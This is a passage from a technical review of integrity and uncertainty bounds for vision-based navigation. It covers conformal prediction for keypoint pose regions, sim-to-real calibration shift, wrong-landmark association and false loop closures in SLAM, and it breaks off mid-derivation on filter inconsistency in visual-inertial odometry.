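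The *ARAIM milestone 2 report* says the satellite navigation system must be able to accept new constellations whose assumed fault rates may be higher at first and then decrease. A camera with little operating experience could also start with a cautiously high fault rate, perhaps while recording images on flights that land by other means, with satellite positions as the reference. But with four corners, a cautious rate soon leaves no finite bound, so this approach would need many more keypoints from the start.

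Simulation can produce rare conditions on demand. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simulator for precision approaches. It flies a prescribed path to one of several modelled airports and generates images from two cameras, along with inertial measurements. The true pose and the runway geometry are known exactly, so a researcher can project the real runway corners into each image and measure any detector's error. The simulator labels each sequence with its conditions, and the researcher can group the errors by airport, weather, distance or degree of occlusion.

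PASS can also inject faults. Changing the weather or sending birds across the view alters the image without changing the path or the geometry. Shifting the stored runway coordinates without moving the rendered runway simulates a faulty map, and altering the camera's calibration simulates an installation error. The modelled runways include one at Los Angeles and one at Shanghai Pudong. Both airports have parallel runways, so PASS would suit a wrong-runway experiment.

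PASS is not itself a monitor. It computes neither a protection level nor an integrity risk, and the paper states that its data cannot replace validation on real flights. What it could supply is the fault rate under each condition $c$, which is only half of what the budget needs:

$$P(\text{fault}) = \sum_c P(c)\, P(\text{fault} \mid c).$$

If low sun on wet tarmac caused a fault in 1 of every 100 approaches simulated under that condition, and 1 in 200 real approaches had that condition, it would contribute 5 faults per 100,000 real approaches. The 1-in-200 frequency has to come from weather and traffic records. The sum of these contributions omits conditions that nobody thought to simulate, however common they are in service.

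The simulated faults also have to resemble real ones. The researchers used a general-purpose vision network to compare 404 simulated images with 469 real ones. In the five runs they list for four types of scenery, between 90 and 95 per cent of the simulated images were closer to real images of their own type, such as desert or coast, than to at least two of the three other types. This is evidence that a simulated desert airport looks like a real one. The comparison did not measure whether a corner detector confuses shoulder and runway equally often in simulated and real images.

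The simulated cameras are also much coarser than the one in Bruvik and colleagues' example. Their focal length is about 960 pixels instead of 7,353, so a 50 m runway at 2 km is 24 pixels wide instead of 184. Fault rates measured with the current PASS would apply only to similarly coarse cameras. For a sharper camera, a researcher would have to render the approaches again and recount the faults.

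## Keypoint regions with guaranteed coverage

A protection level depends on a fault rate and on sigmas that match the ordinary keypoint errors, both of which are hard to establish for a camera. The method in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) needs neither. It runs a finished keypoint detector on images whose true keypoints are known and measures the detector's errors. It then uses those errors to draw regions in new images that are large enough to contain all the true keypoints with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. This technique, called conformal prediction, assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but it does assume that the new images resemble the old ones in a precisely defined sense.

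### How large to draw a region

Suppose a detector locates a single keypoint, and an engineer measures its pixel error on nine labelled calibration images, which were not used to train it. The largest error is 2 pixels. The error in a tenth image is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest. A circle of radius 2 pixels around the detected point in that image therefore has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true point.

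With $n$ calibration images and a permitted miss rate $a$, the radius is the calibration error of rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. If this rank is $n+1$, no calibration error is large enough and the region is infinite. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026), which applies the same rule to robots that build maps, handles this case by adding an infinite error to the list.

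The ranks are equally likely if the images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally probable. Images drawn independently from one source are exchangeable, but calibration images from clear days and a new image from an approach in fog are not.

Yang and Pavone's detector outputs a heatmap for each keypoint. Write $y_k$ for the most probable pixel, $w_k$ for the probability the network gives it, and $y_k^*$ for the true location. They give each image one score,

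$$s = \max_k\, w_k \lVert y_k^* - y_k \rVert,$$

which is largest when the network is confident and wrong. If $q$ is the calibration score of the required rank, each keypoint gets a circle of radius $q/w_k$. With $q = 2$, a keypoint with a peak probability of 0.4 gets a radius of 5 pixels, and one with a peak probability of 0.1 gets 20 pixels.

Because the score uses the worst keypoint, the 90 per cent guarantee applies to all the circles at once. But one badly placed keypoint per image is enough to enlarge every circle. The usual remedy is a function that dampens large errors, but Yang and Pavone prove that applying it to each keypoint separately has no effect, because it leaves the ranks unchanged.

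They also draw ellipses from the spread of the heatmap. Klushyn and colleagues draw 95 per cent ellipses around runway corners too, but size them using a fitted Gaussian.

### From regions to a set of poses

The pose uncertainty set contains every pose that would place all the keypoints inside their regions. The true pose is in the set exactly when the true keypoints are in their regions, so the 90 per cent coverage also holds for the pose, without a linear approximation.

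In the simplified runway example, the two near edges are 183.8 pixels apart at a distance of 2,000 m. If each edge has a margin of 2 pixels either way, the true width is between 179.8 and 187.8 pixels, so the distance is between 1,957 and 2,044 m, and the worst-case error is about 44 m.

If the detector places one edge 20 pixels too far out, the set runs from 1,769 to 1,840 m. It looks normal but excludes the true distance. If the detector also finds the painted centreline correctly, again with a margin of 2 pixels, no pose fits all three lines and the set is empty. An empty set is therefore a warning sign, much like a large residual. Wider regions make this check less sensitive, because with margins of 5 pixels or more, some pose would fit all three lines despite the misread edge.

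For a full pose, each circle becomes a quadratic inequality in the rotation and position. Yang and Pavone sample poses from the set, average them, and look for the pose in the set furthest from that average. This maximisation is hard to solve directly, so they replace it with an easier problem whose maximum is never smaller. The resulting bound is valid but may be larger than necessary.

### Eight objects on a table

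Yang and Pavone tested the method on LineMOD-Occlusion, a collection of 1,214 images of eight objects on a table, and calibrated it on 200 of them. When the permitted miss rate was 10 per cent, the pose set contained the true pose in about 90 per cent of the images. When the permitted rate was 40 per cent, it contained the true pose in about 60 per cent. For most objects, coverage was within 5 percentage points of the target.

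The 200 calibration images apparently remained in the test set. This makes only a small difference, because they are a sixth of the total and their coverage is 90.5 per cent by construction (181 of 200).

Whenever the set contained the true pose, the bound exceeded the actual error, as it must. For most images the bounds were reasonably close to the actual error, but some allowed a rotation error of 180°, which rules out no orientation. This was the usual result for one object, an egg box, whose keypoint regions were about ten times as large as those of the other objects. Yang and Pavone attribute the large regions to inconsistent orientation labels in the dataset.

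They count the egg box as a success for the method, because the large uncertainty would warn a user. The uncertainty is large because the calibration images had the same problem as the test images. The case also shows that conformal prediction measures errors against the labels, so wrong labels produce regions designed to contain the wrong points.

Each bound took about 8 seconds to compute. A looser version took 0.1 seconds, but at the 10 per cent miss rate it never gave a rotation bound below 100°.

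Later methods compute the bounds much faster. *CLOSURE* (2024) takes less than 0.3 seconds on a graphics card, but it approximates the smallest enclosing ball from the inside, so its result can be too small and it loses the guarantee. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone, 2025) keeps the guarantee and encloses the pose set in an ellipsoid instead of a sphere. An ellipsoid can be long in the viewing direction, where estimates from a single camera are least certain, and narrow in the others. A basic version takes 39 milliseconds and a tighter one takes 548, and the position bounds are orders of magnitude smaller in volume than the earlier ones.

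Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrate each keypoint separately. On LineMOD-Occlusion, 90.7 per cent of the keypoints were inside their regions, but the pose set contained the true pose in only 68.5 per cent of the images, because a single missed keypoint is enough to exclude it. With ten keypoints and independent errors, the figure would be 35 per cent. This drop, which they present as a correction to Yang and Pavone, does not apply to a score that already takes the worst keypoint. Their ellipsoids contained the true pose in 91.1 per cent of the images. They call this a coincidence, because the ellipsoid is larger than the pose set it encloses and the extra volume happened to make up for the lost coverage.

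### A margin around the runway

In flight, a separate detector has to find the crop for the runway-corner network. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) apply conformal prediction to this step in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. They widen the box that a YOLO detector draws around the runway so that it contains the whole runway with 70 per cent probability. To make the guarantee cover all four sides together, they allow each side a miss rate of 7.5 per cent, a quarter of the total 30 per cent.

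On images from LARD, the public runway dataset, the widened boxes contained the whole runway 73.9 to 77.1 per cent of the time, depending on the detector and the type of margin. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels on each side. The original boxes overlapped the runway very well but hardly ever contained all of it. On a measure that counts only boxes containing the whole runway, the original boxes scored about 1 out of 100, and the widened boxes scored 53 to 57.

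A miss rate of 30 per cent is suitable for a demonstration but far too high for a landing. The guarantee also covers only the box, not the corners or the pose. LARD labels one runway per image, so the test gives no information about airports where the detector could choose a parallel runway.

### What the 90 per cent refers to

The guarantee holds on average over new images and over the choice of calibration images. It does not hold for each image, or exactly for a given calibration set. With 200 calibration images and a target of 90 per cent, the coverage for a given set is usually between 86 and 94 per cent.

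The coverage guarantee does not hold for each kind of image either. If a tenth of the images contain fog, a system could cover 95 per cent of the clear images and only 45 per cent of the foggy ones, and still reach 90 per cent overall. An engineer can calibrate separately for foggy images, but this requires enough labelled examples and a reliable way to recognise fog.

Yang and Pavone's score also concentrates the misses where they do most harm. The score is high when the network is confident and wrong, and the images with the highest scores fall outside the guarantee. For example, a keypoint that is 30 pixels out and has a peak probability of 0.4 scores 12. With a threshold of 2, its circle has a radius of only 5 pixels. The 10 per cent of images that the method is allowed to miss are therefore largely those with a wrong pose and low reported uncertainty.

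The method still has advantages over a learned sigma. The coverage holds for any error distribution, including one with heavy tails, and even if the network's confidence is worthless, although poor confidence values make the regions larger than necessary. A manufacturer can also add the regions to a detector that has already passed its tests, because the network does not change.

Conformal prediction also accounts for errors that several keypoints share. A protection level built on fault hypotheses covers only the combinations of faults it lists, whereas a calibration score measures the distance from the truth, whatever caused the error. In the example of parallel runways 400 m apart, choosing the wrong runway puts the corners about 1,470 pixels off at a range of 2 km. If the detector did this in 2 per cent of the calibration images at that range, regions meant to cover 99 per cent would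 have to be roughly that large, which would make them useless for landing but not misleading. Regions meant to cover 90 per cent might be no larger as a result of these errors.

The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability. Yang and Pavone argue that this holds for LineMOD-Occlusion because the photographers spread their viewpoints evenly and took at most one image from each, but warn that it typically fails for frames from a single video. Shaikewitz and colleagues took 200 frames at random from a drone's video of a model car and tested on the rest. The random choice makes the frames exchangeable even though neighbouring ones are nearly identical, but the guarantee then applies only to other frames of the same video, not to new flights.

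*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) acknowledges that its samples are not exchangeable, because samples from one run depend on each other and the separate test flight used a different controller. The researchers calibrated on 481 samples from seven runs, picking a random tenth of each run to weaken the dependence. On the test flight, the regions covered 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6 per cent. If whole runs are the exchangeable units, a finite 90 per cent region needs at least nine calibration runs, but there were only seven.

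### How many images a rare miss requires

A worst-case error of 44 m resembles a protection level, and a designer could likewise compare it with an alert limit. Bruvik and colleagues object that conformal methods do not divide a permitted integrity risk among possible faults. The miss rate is a more basic obstacle, because it is at least 10 per cent in these experiments, which is at least 500,000 times the Category I limit.

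The rank formula shows what that would take. A region is finite only if the required rank is at most $n$, which gives

$$n \geq \frac{1}{a} - 1.$$

With the minimum number of calibration images, the region is as large as the largest error in the calibration set. The guarantee then holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a manufacturer has only one, and there is a 37 per cent chance that the true miss rate with that set is higher than $a$. The last column shows how many images are needed to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, still using the largest error as the threshold.

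| Permitted miss rate | Minimum for a finite region | For 95 per cent confidence in one calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | about 30,000 |
| 2 in 10 million | about 5 million | about 15 million |
| 1 in 10 million | about 10 million | about 30 million |

The exchangeable unit should be the approach, scored by its worst image, because images from one approach are too similar to count separately and the Category I limit of 2 in 10 million applies per approach. A fleet that recorded 1,000 approaches a day with known true poses would need nearly 14 years to collect 5 million. Throughout that time, the network would have to stay the same and the mix of airports and weather would have to stay similar.

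More data might not make the regions usable. The largest error in 5 million approaches may well come from identifying the wrong runway, and the regions would have to be large enough to cover that error.

A designer could accept a higher miss rate from the regions and add a separate monitor to catch the misses. Regions with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 need data from about 10,000 approaches, or 30,000 for 95 per cent confidence. A monitor that overlooks at most 1 in 500 of those misses would bring the combined rate down to at most 2 in 10 million. But the monitor must achieve that rate on the particular errors the regions miss, and a consistency check on the same keypoints would probably overlook many of them.

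### Calibrating on one kind of image and flying in another

Exchangeability is especially hard to achieve for spacecraft, because there are hardly any labelled images of satellites in orbit. Engineers train and calibrate on computer-generated images, but the camera then takes real ones. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured the effect of this difference with Yang and Pavone's method. They used 6,740 real test images taken under diffuse light and 2,791 taken under a direct lamp that causes glare, all showing a laboratory model of a satellite with 11 keypoints.

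As a remedy, they also tried an image-translation network that makes the synthetic calibration images look like the real ones. It keeps the satellite's outline and position, so the pose labels stay valid. The table shows the results with one of their two translation networks. A silent failure is a nonempty pose set that excludes the true pose. The remaining images gave an empty set.

| Light and target coverage | Covered, synthetic calibration | Silent failures, synthetic | Covered, translated calibration | Silent failures, translated |
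|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse, 90% | 80.4% | 8.0% | 93.6% | 2.9% |
| Diffuse, 80% | 31.2% | 41.3% | 92.8% | 2.2% |
| Diffuse, 70% | 10.4% | 43.5% | 92.1% | 1.3% |
| Direct, 90% | 66.0% | 18.1% | 92.9% | 2.9% |
| Direct, 80% | 10.6% | 40.9% | 91.3% | 2.6% |
| Direct, 70% | 1.5% | 26.0% | 87.9% | 3.1% |

With synthetic calibration, coverage under the direct lamp was 66 per cent instead of the promised 90 per cent, and the output of the silent failures showed no sign of the problem. Translation corrected most of the shortfall but made the regions much larger. In the example images at the 90 per cent level, the median radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

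The repair is limited because coverage with translated images hardly changed with the target. At a target of 95 per cent, it fell slightly short, at 94.5 and 93.7 per cent. Chenni and colleagues suggest that on a small share of real images, the ones that matter at low miss rates, the network's errors exceed every threshold they tried.

Translation also requires unlabelled real images, in advance, of the conditions the system will face. The experiment favoured the method because the translation networks trained on the real images from the test set, though without their labels.

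A general inequality describes what any mismatch can cost:

$$\text{coverage} \geq 1 - a - d,$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the calibration scores and the real scores, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. If $d$ is 0.05, a 90 per cent guarantee falls to 85 per cent, which may be tolerable. At aviation miss rates it is not: if $d$ is only 1 in 10,000, the inequality permits a miss rate 500 times the Category I limit, however small $a$ is. Chenni and colleagues note that nobody can measure $d$ without labelled real images, so the inequality explains when translation should work but guarantees nothing in operation.

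Zouzou and colleagues mention another extension, which uses networks whose output provably cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The regions can then allow for any input change up to a stated size. This assumes that the change is small when measured pixel by pixel, which is plausible for sensor noise but not for fog or glare. *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (2026) scores the pose of a body-worn camera directly instead of scoring keypoints, and argues that such cameras need an adaptive form of conformal prediction.

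### Proving a bound for specified image changes

Formal verification uses a proof instead of a calibration sample. An engineer chooses an image and a set of permitted changes, such as making each pixel up to 2 per cent brighter or darker. Software then computes, layer by layer, a range containing every value the network could produce under those changes. If the final range keeps each keypoint within its tolerance, no permitted change can move a keypoint outside its tolerance.

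Such a proof holds for every image in the set and does not assume exchangeability, but it covers only the changes the engineer has specified, around the images the engineer has checked. Conformal prediction, by contrast, does not require a mathematical description of fog if the calibration images contain enough of it, but its regions may still miss the keypoints in some foggy images.

*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) criticises the closest earlier work for considering only very slight perturbations and for leaving out the solver that turns keypoints into a pose. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies all the keypoints jointly, whereas earlier methods verified them one at a time. Verifying them separately is safe but pessimistic, because the resulting ranges include combinations of keypoint errors that no single image could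 produce. In conformal prediction, by contrast, treating the keypoints separately overstates the guaranteed coverage of the pose.

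## Matching the wrong window, building or place

Software that estimates a camera's pose from the surrounding buildings has to measure pixel positions accurately and also match each feature in the image to the right object in the map, a step known as data association. On a street full of identical windows, it can easily choose the wrong window, and the resulting pose is then wrong even though it is precise and fits the image well.

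### One window too far

Suppose a drone flies along a wall with a long row of identical windows 3 m apart. Its camera is 20 m from the wall, has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and sees five windows, 150 pixels apart in the image. An inertial sensor supplies the orientation, and the detector finds the centre of each window with 1 pixel of noise. One pixel corresponds to 2 cm on the wall, so the five windows together give the drone's position along the wall with a standard deviation of about 0.9 cm.

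If the software pairs every window with its right-hand neighbour in the map, the solver places the drone 3 m too far to the right. The row looks the same from there, so the fit is as good as before. Real windows are not spaced perfectly evenly, but deviations of a few millimetres change the residuals by only a fraction of a pixel. The sigma is still 0.9 cm, so the error is more than 300 sigmas. The covariance formula has no term for the probability that the matches are wrong.

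Matching the wrong window, building or place is a common-mode error, like choosing the wrong parallel runway. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* describes association faults as a reordering of the measurements rather than a bias added to them, because every pixel location may be accurate.

The main protection is the drone's predicted position. If the software picks the match closest to the prediction, it chooses the wrong window only when the prediction is off by more than 1.5 m, half the spacing. The table assumes that the prediction error is Gaussian:

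| Sigma of the prediction | Chance of a wrong window | Typical (root-mean-square) error after the fix | Reported sigma after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 6 in 10 million | 0.9 cm | 0.9 cm |
| 0.5 m | 1 in 370 | 16 cm | 0.9 cm |
| 1 m | 13 in 100 | 1.1 m | 0.9 cm |

In the last row, the camera increases the typical position error from 1 m to 1.1 m, while the reported sigma falls from 1 m to 0.9 cm. Keeping the chance of a wrong window below 2 in 10 million requires a prediction sigma of about 29 cm or less, and that sigma must be correct. If the filter reports 29 cm when the true figure is 50 cm, the software picks the wrong window once in 370 times.

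A wrong match also tends to repeat. The filter predicts the next position from the false one, so the wrong window is the closest match in the next image too. The error can last until the drone reaches something that breaks the pattern, such as the end of the row.

### Bounding the risk over all wrong matches

In *Quantifying Feature Association Error in Camera-based Positioning*, Zhu, Joerger and Meurer derive an upper limit on the probability of hazardously misleading information when a camera views identical landmarks. They adapt a method for laser scanners from Joerger and Pervan's *Quantifying Safety of Laser-Based Navigation* (2019).

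Each landmark is a group of points in a known arrangement. There are six ways to pair three detected landmarks with three in the map, and only one is correct. For each ordering $i$, the software computes the Kalman filter's innovation $\gamma_i$, the measured minus the predicted pixel locations. It then adopts the ordering with the smallest weighted length,

$$\Gamma_i = \gamma_i^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} \gamma_i,$$

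where $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of the innovation. For the correct ordering, $i = 0$, the innovation contains only noise. A wrong ordering adds a bias $b_i$. As with the windows, the correct ordering wins if the noise is shorter than half the distance to the nearest wrong one. In squared lengths, a half becomes a quarter:

$$P(\text{correct}) \geq P\left(\Gamma_0 < \min_i \tfrac{1}{4}\, b_i^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} b_i\right).$$

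The method multiplies these probabilities over all the images since the start to get $P_c$, the probability that every match so far was correct. It also assumes that any wrong match is hazardous, which gives

$$P_{\text{HMI}} \leq 1 - (1 - P_0)\, P_c.$$

$P_0$ is the probability of hazardously misleading information when all the matches are correct, and it comes from a separate analysis of the other errors.

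Because $P_c$ is a product, it can only fall. If the first image, taken from far away, has a 1 per cent chance of a wrong match, the limit stays above 1 per cent however close the camera gets. Even at a risk of 1 in 10 million per image, two images would use up the 2 in 10 million that Category I allows for a whole approach. A designer would therefore want to start using the landmarks only once the camera is close enough.

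The simulation shows where that point might be. A camera moves towards three identical chessboards on one side of its path. The simulation includes 1 pixel of noise, and the motion model adds an uncertainty of 0.5 m and 0.1 radians (about 6°) at each step. With only the four outer corners of each board, the probability of a wrong match was below 1 in 10 million by the tenth image. With all 35 corners, it was that low by the fifth. The paper reports only this simulation, although its introduction mentions experimental results.

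The printed formula also takes the minimum over two alternatives, although three boards have five wrong orderings. This is probably a misprint. If the code also used only two, it may have left out the ordering most easily confused with the correct one.

A more serious limitation is that the method considers only reorderings of landmarks that are all in view. In the long row of windows, the dangerous mistake pairs windows 4 to 8 with windows 5 to 9, one of which is outside the image. The limit does not cover this mistake because it is not a reordering of the same five windows. *A New Approach to Unwanted-Object Detection in GNSS/LiDAR-Based Navigation* reports that earlier research on laser scanners had relaxed this assumption by considering wrong matches with all the landmarks around the vehicle. The paper also covers objects that are not in the map, such as a passing car that the software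 extracts as a landmark.

The limit can be far too cautious for the mistakes it does cover. Three boards with four corners each give 24 measurements. Suppose there is one wrong ordering, far enough from the correct one that noise would make the software choose it once in 10 million times. The formula then guarantees only about a 70 per cent chance of a correct match, because it includes the noise in all 24 measurements, although only the part that points towards the wrong ordering can cause the mistake.

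Joerger, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Data Association Using Innovation Projections for Landmark-Based Localization*, acknowledge that the 2019 limit was overly conservative and introduce a new criterion for choosing the match. A related thesis, *Uncertainty Quantification of Tightly Integrated LiDAR/IMU Localization Algorithms*, explains that this criterion gives a tight limit because it uses projections of the innovation instead of its length. The thesis also finds that adding inertial sensors to a laser scanner reduces the risk of a wrong match, as expected from the effect of the prediction sigma in the row of windows.

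### False loop closures

In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot builds its map as it moves, and it can mistake one whole place for another. The position estimate drifts as small motion errors add up, and the program corrects the drift through loop closure. When the current view resembles an earlier one, the program assumes that the robot has returned to the same place and adds a measurement that links the two poses. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats loop closure as data association for whole places. It explains that a false loop closure can severely distort the map, so many systems reject doubtful ones even if that means missing some true ones.

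Suppose a robot has driven 100 m down a corridor with identical doors, and the position estimate from its motion tracking, or odometry, now has a sigma of 2 m. The program confuses the door in front of the robot with one 5 m further back that it saw on an earlier trip, and gives this match a sigma of 0.1 m. The match would pass the 99 per cent gate described earlier, because $d^2$ is 25 / 4.01 = 6.2, below the limit of 6.63. The estimate then moves back by almost 5 m and its sigma shrinks from 2 m to 0.1 m, so the error is about 50 times the new sigma.

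A SLAM program also corrects the path the robot has already travelled. If the robot recorded 100 steps of 1 m, each with a sigma of 20 cm, the program shortens every step by about 5 cm. No single step looks wrong, but the corridor in the map is now 95 m long instead of 100 m.

Sansoni and Tosetti (2025), in *The SLAM Confidence Trap*, warn that a false loop closure can make a SLAM system overconfident in a wrong position, often without any sign in the standard accuracy measures. They trace part of the problem to optimisation software such as g2o, which requires the user to supply an information matrix (the inverse of a covariance) for each measurement but does not check whether the matrix is realistic. They add that researchers now rarely run the chi-squared test on their solutions. This is a position paper and does not measure how often false closures lead to overconfidence.

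*HuMemSLAM* (2026) compares a new place-recognition method with ORB-SLAM3, a later version of ORB-SLAM, in a parking garage whose levels look alike. ORB-SLAM3 accepted 10 false loop closures, about 8 per cent of its total, while the new method accepted one. ORB-SLAM3 made 43 more closures overall, but its position error was larger (3.6 m versus 3.0 m). ORB-SLAM3 can also find its position again in an old map after losing track, but it does not quantify the risk of choosing the wrong place, according to *Integrity of Visual Navigation*.

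A stricter threshold on image similarity does not solve this, because two garage levels may look the same. *3D Foundation Model-Based Loop Closing for Decentralized Collaborative SLAM* (2026) found that a similarity score alone could not separate true matches from false ones. Its method compares a second network's confidence in the loop match with that network's confidence in a match between successive images.

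### When false matches agree with one another

The back end is the part of a SLAM program that computes the poses from all the measurements. Ordinary least squares gives a bad loop closure great influence, because the cost grows with the square of its residual. A robust back end limits that influence. Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, use a cost that stops growing at a threshold $c$:

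$$f_c(r) = \min(r^2, c^2).$$

The program can therefore reject a closure for a fixed penalty of $c^2$. Other robust methods increase the covariance of suspicious closures or let the optimiser switch off individual closures.

Suppose the false closure in the corridor is 20 m out instead of 5 m. Accepting it would stretch the odometry by ten sigmas, for a penalty of 100. With a threshold of three sigmas, the penalty for rejecting it is 9, so the program rejects it. But if the robot keeps driving past identical doors, it may collect twelve false closures that all imply the same 20 m shift. The penalty for rejecting all twelve is 108, while the penalty for accepting them is still about 100, because one shift satisfies them all. Unless enough true closures contradict them, the program accepts the false ones, and its sigma becomes even smaller than with one closure.

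Another approach is to find the largest set of loop closures that agree with one another. *Kimera* (2019), a mapping and localisation program, does this after checking each closure against the odometry, because a false match between identical rooms on different floors can pass its geometric tests. The method works well against scattered errors but chooses the wrong set if the false closures agree with one another and outnumber the true ones.

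Tests with random errors reveal little about how well a method copes when a robot mistakes one place for another. *Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (2022) replaced randomly chosen loop closures with random poses, and the best methods still found an acceptable path when 90 per cent of the closures were false. Random poses rarely agree with one another, but a robot that mistakes one corridor for another produces a series of errors that do.

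Lajoie and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid with groups of loop closures, where each group was either entirely true or entirely false. They added a term to the objective function that penalises accepting one closure and rejecting its neighbour. With this term, the method rejected every false closure even when half of all the closures were false, and it kept all the true ones. Without it, the method still rejected most of the false closures.

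Lajoie and colleagues also added 20 false closures, in random groups, to three real datasets. On one dataset, the established robust method Vertigo had an average position error 34 times as large as their method's, about the same as with odometry alone. DCS, another established method, did equally badly with its recommended setting but well with a different one. They suggest that such methods also tend to discard good measurements. On a dataset with very accurate odometry, all the methods did well.

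The neighbour term does not solve the problem of the twelve doors. Its value is the same whether the program accepts all twelve closures or rejects them all, so accepting them still gives a lower total penalty. The term helps when some closures in a group look false and others look plausible. The program still accepts a group that fits the path well enough as a whole.

*Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026) describes the two main approaches to robust back ends as very effective against look-alike places, but insufficient against robots that deliberately report false information.

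### Learning the bound from images

A bound over wrong matches needs an explicit list of landmarks, which many newer systems lack because they use a neural network to compare the whole image with a map. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (Gupta and Gao, 2021) was an early attempt to learn a protection level for such a system.

The map is a cloud of points from a lidar, a laser scanner. The software renders a depth image of the map as seen from the car's estimated position. One network compares this image with the camera image and outputs the error in the estimated position, and a second network outputs a covariance for that error.

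The software checks how reliable the answer is by repeating the comparison from 24 random poses around the estimate, up to 1 m and 5° away in each direction. Since the offset of each pose is known, every comparison gives another value for the same position error. The 24 values agree if the networks work well, and any disagreement means the uncertainty is larger than the covariance alone implies. The software gives less weight to outlying values, combines all 24 into a mixture of Gaussians, and takes the bound that should contain the error 99 per cent of the time.

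Gupta and Gao trained the networks on drives from KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, and tested them on 4,441 images from another drive in the same dataset:

| Direction | Alarm limit | Errors beyond the bound, covariance alone | Errors beyond the bound, full method | Average margin, full method | False-alarm rate, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 0.85 m | 5% | 1% | 0.49 m | 47% |
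| Along the road | 1.50 m | 5% | 1% | 0.77 m | 40% |
| Vertical | 1.47 m | 2% | under 1% | 0.38 m | 14% |

The margin is the average distance between the bound and the actual error in normal operation, and the false-alarm rate is a weighted share of the alarms that were unnecessary. The covariance alone clearly understated the uncertainty, and up to five times as many errors exceeded the bound as intended. The repeated comparisons corrected this but made the bounds somewhat larger. In a larger sample of 15,000 estimates, many of the errors beyond the bound occurred when the bound already exceeded the alarm limit, so the system would have raised an alarm anyway.

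When Gupta and Gao aimed for a risk below 1 per cent, either their method's failure rate did not fall to match or the bounds and false alarms grew considerably. A risk of 1 per cent per image is 50,000 times the risk that Category I allows for a whole approach.

The test also left out the kind of mistake that the row of windows causes, because every starting estimate was within 2 m of the true position and the windows are 3 m apart. Gupta and Gao expect repetitive surroundings to make the 24 answers disagree, which is plausible if the pattern repeats within a metre or so. But if the estimate is already one window off, all 24 poses lie within a metre of the false position on each axis, and the answers will probably agree on that position. The map also came from the same drives as the images, so the test did not show how well the method works on a street that has changed since it was mapped.

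Later work has focused on describing the errors more accurately. Wu and Campbell (2025), in *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles*, train a small model that predicts the error distribution for each pair of matched images. They tested it on drives in sun, at night and in snow, and found that in poor weather and light the errors were not Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians predicted them better. *U-ViLAR* (2025) uses learned uncertainty in both the matching and the final position. Its reported uncertainty tended to rise with the actual error, which helps a filter weight the result but does not limit how large an error can be.

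A mixture can put a peak at each of two neighbouring windows, which a single covariance cannot do. The network can learn the right height for the second peak only if its training images include enough wrong matches.

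## Visual-inertial odometry that becomes too certain

Visual-inertial odometry tracks a vehicle's motion by combining a camera with an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes. The covariance of its estimates can become far too small even if the software matches every image feature to the right object. The filter's linear approximation can add information that the sensors did not supply, and disturbances such as motion blur can cause errors that the noise model does not include.

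### What a camera and an IMU cannot measure

If someone moved a whole building 10 m east and turned it 30°, with a drone inside, the drone's images and IMU readings would be the same as before. The drone's three global position coordinates and its heading (yaw) are therefore unobservable from these two sensors, however long it flies. It can work out its roll and pitch because the accelerometers sense the direction of gravity.

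The software takes a starting position and heading as given and tracks the motion from there. Its uncertainty grows as small errors add up. Recognising a landmark from the start of the flight can remove the accumulated drift, but it cannot reduce the heading uncertainty below its initial value.

Many systems use an extended Kalman filter (EKF), which approximates curved relationships as straight lines around the current estimate. In a standard EKF, the standard deviation of the heading estimate falls below its starting value as images arrive, although the images contain no information about global heading. *Know What You Don't Know* (Lisus, Cohen and Forbes, 2023) traces the first report of such inconsistency to a 2001 paper by Julier and Uhlmann.

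### A heading measured by mistake

Suppose a drone hovers with a landmark about 1 m in front of it. There are two unknowns, the landmark's sideways position on the map, $p$, and the drone's heading, $\theta$, both close to zero. A stereo camera measures how far the landmark lies to one side of the camera's axis. For small angles, this is

$$y = p - d\,\theta,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the landmark. At a distance of 1 m, turning the drone by 0.01 radians and moving the landmark 1 cm sideways on the map leaves the measurement unchanged.

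The Jacobian row for this measurement is $(1, -d)$. The filter has only an estimate of $d$, so it uses that. If later images change the estimate from 1.0 m to 1.1 m, the row changes from $(1, -1.0)$ to $(1, -1.1)$.

Each row leaves one combination of the unknowns unmeasured. With the first row it is 1 cm of landmark shift per 0.01 radians of heading, and with the second it is 1.1 cm. No combination stays unmeasured under both rows. Subtracting one row from the other removes $p$ and leaves $0.1\,\theta$, so the filter's equations treat the heading as measured. Stacking the rows gives

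$$H^\top H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2.1 \\ -2.1 & 2.21 \end{pmatrix},$$

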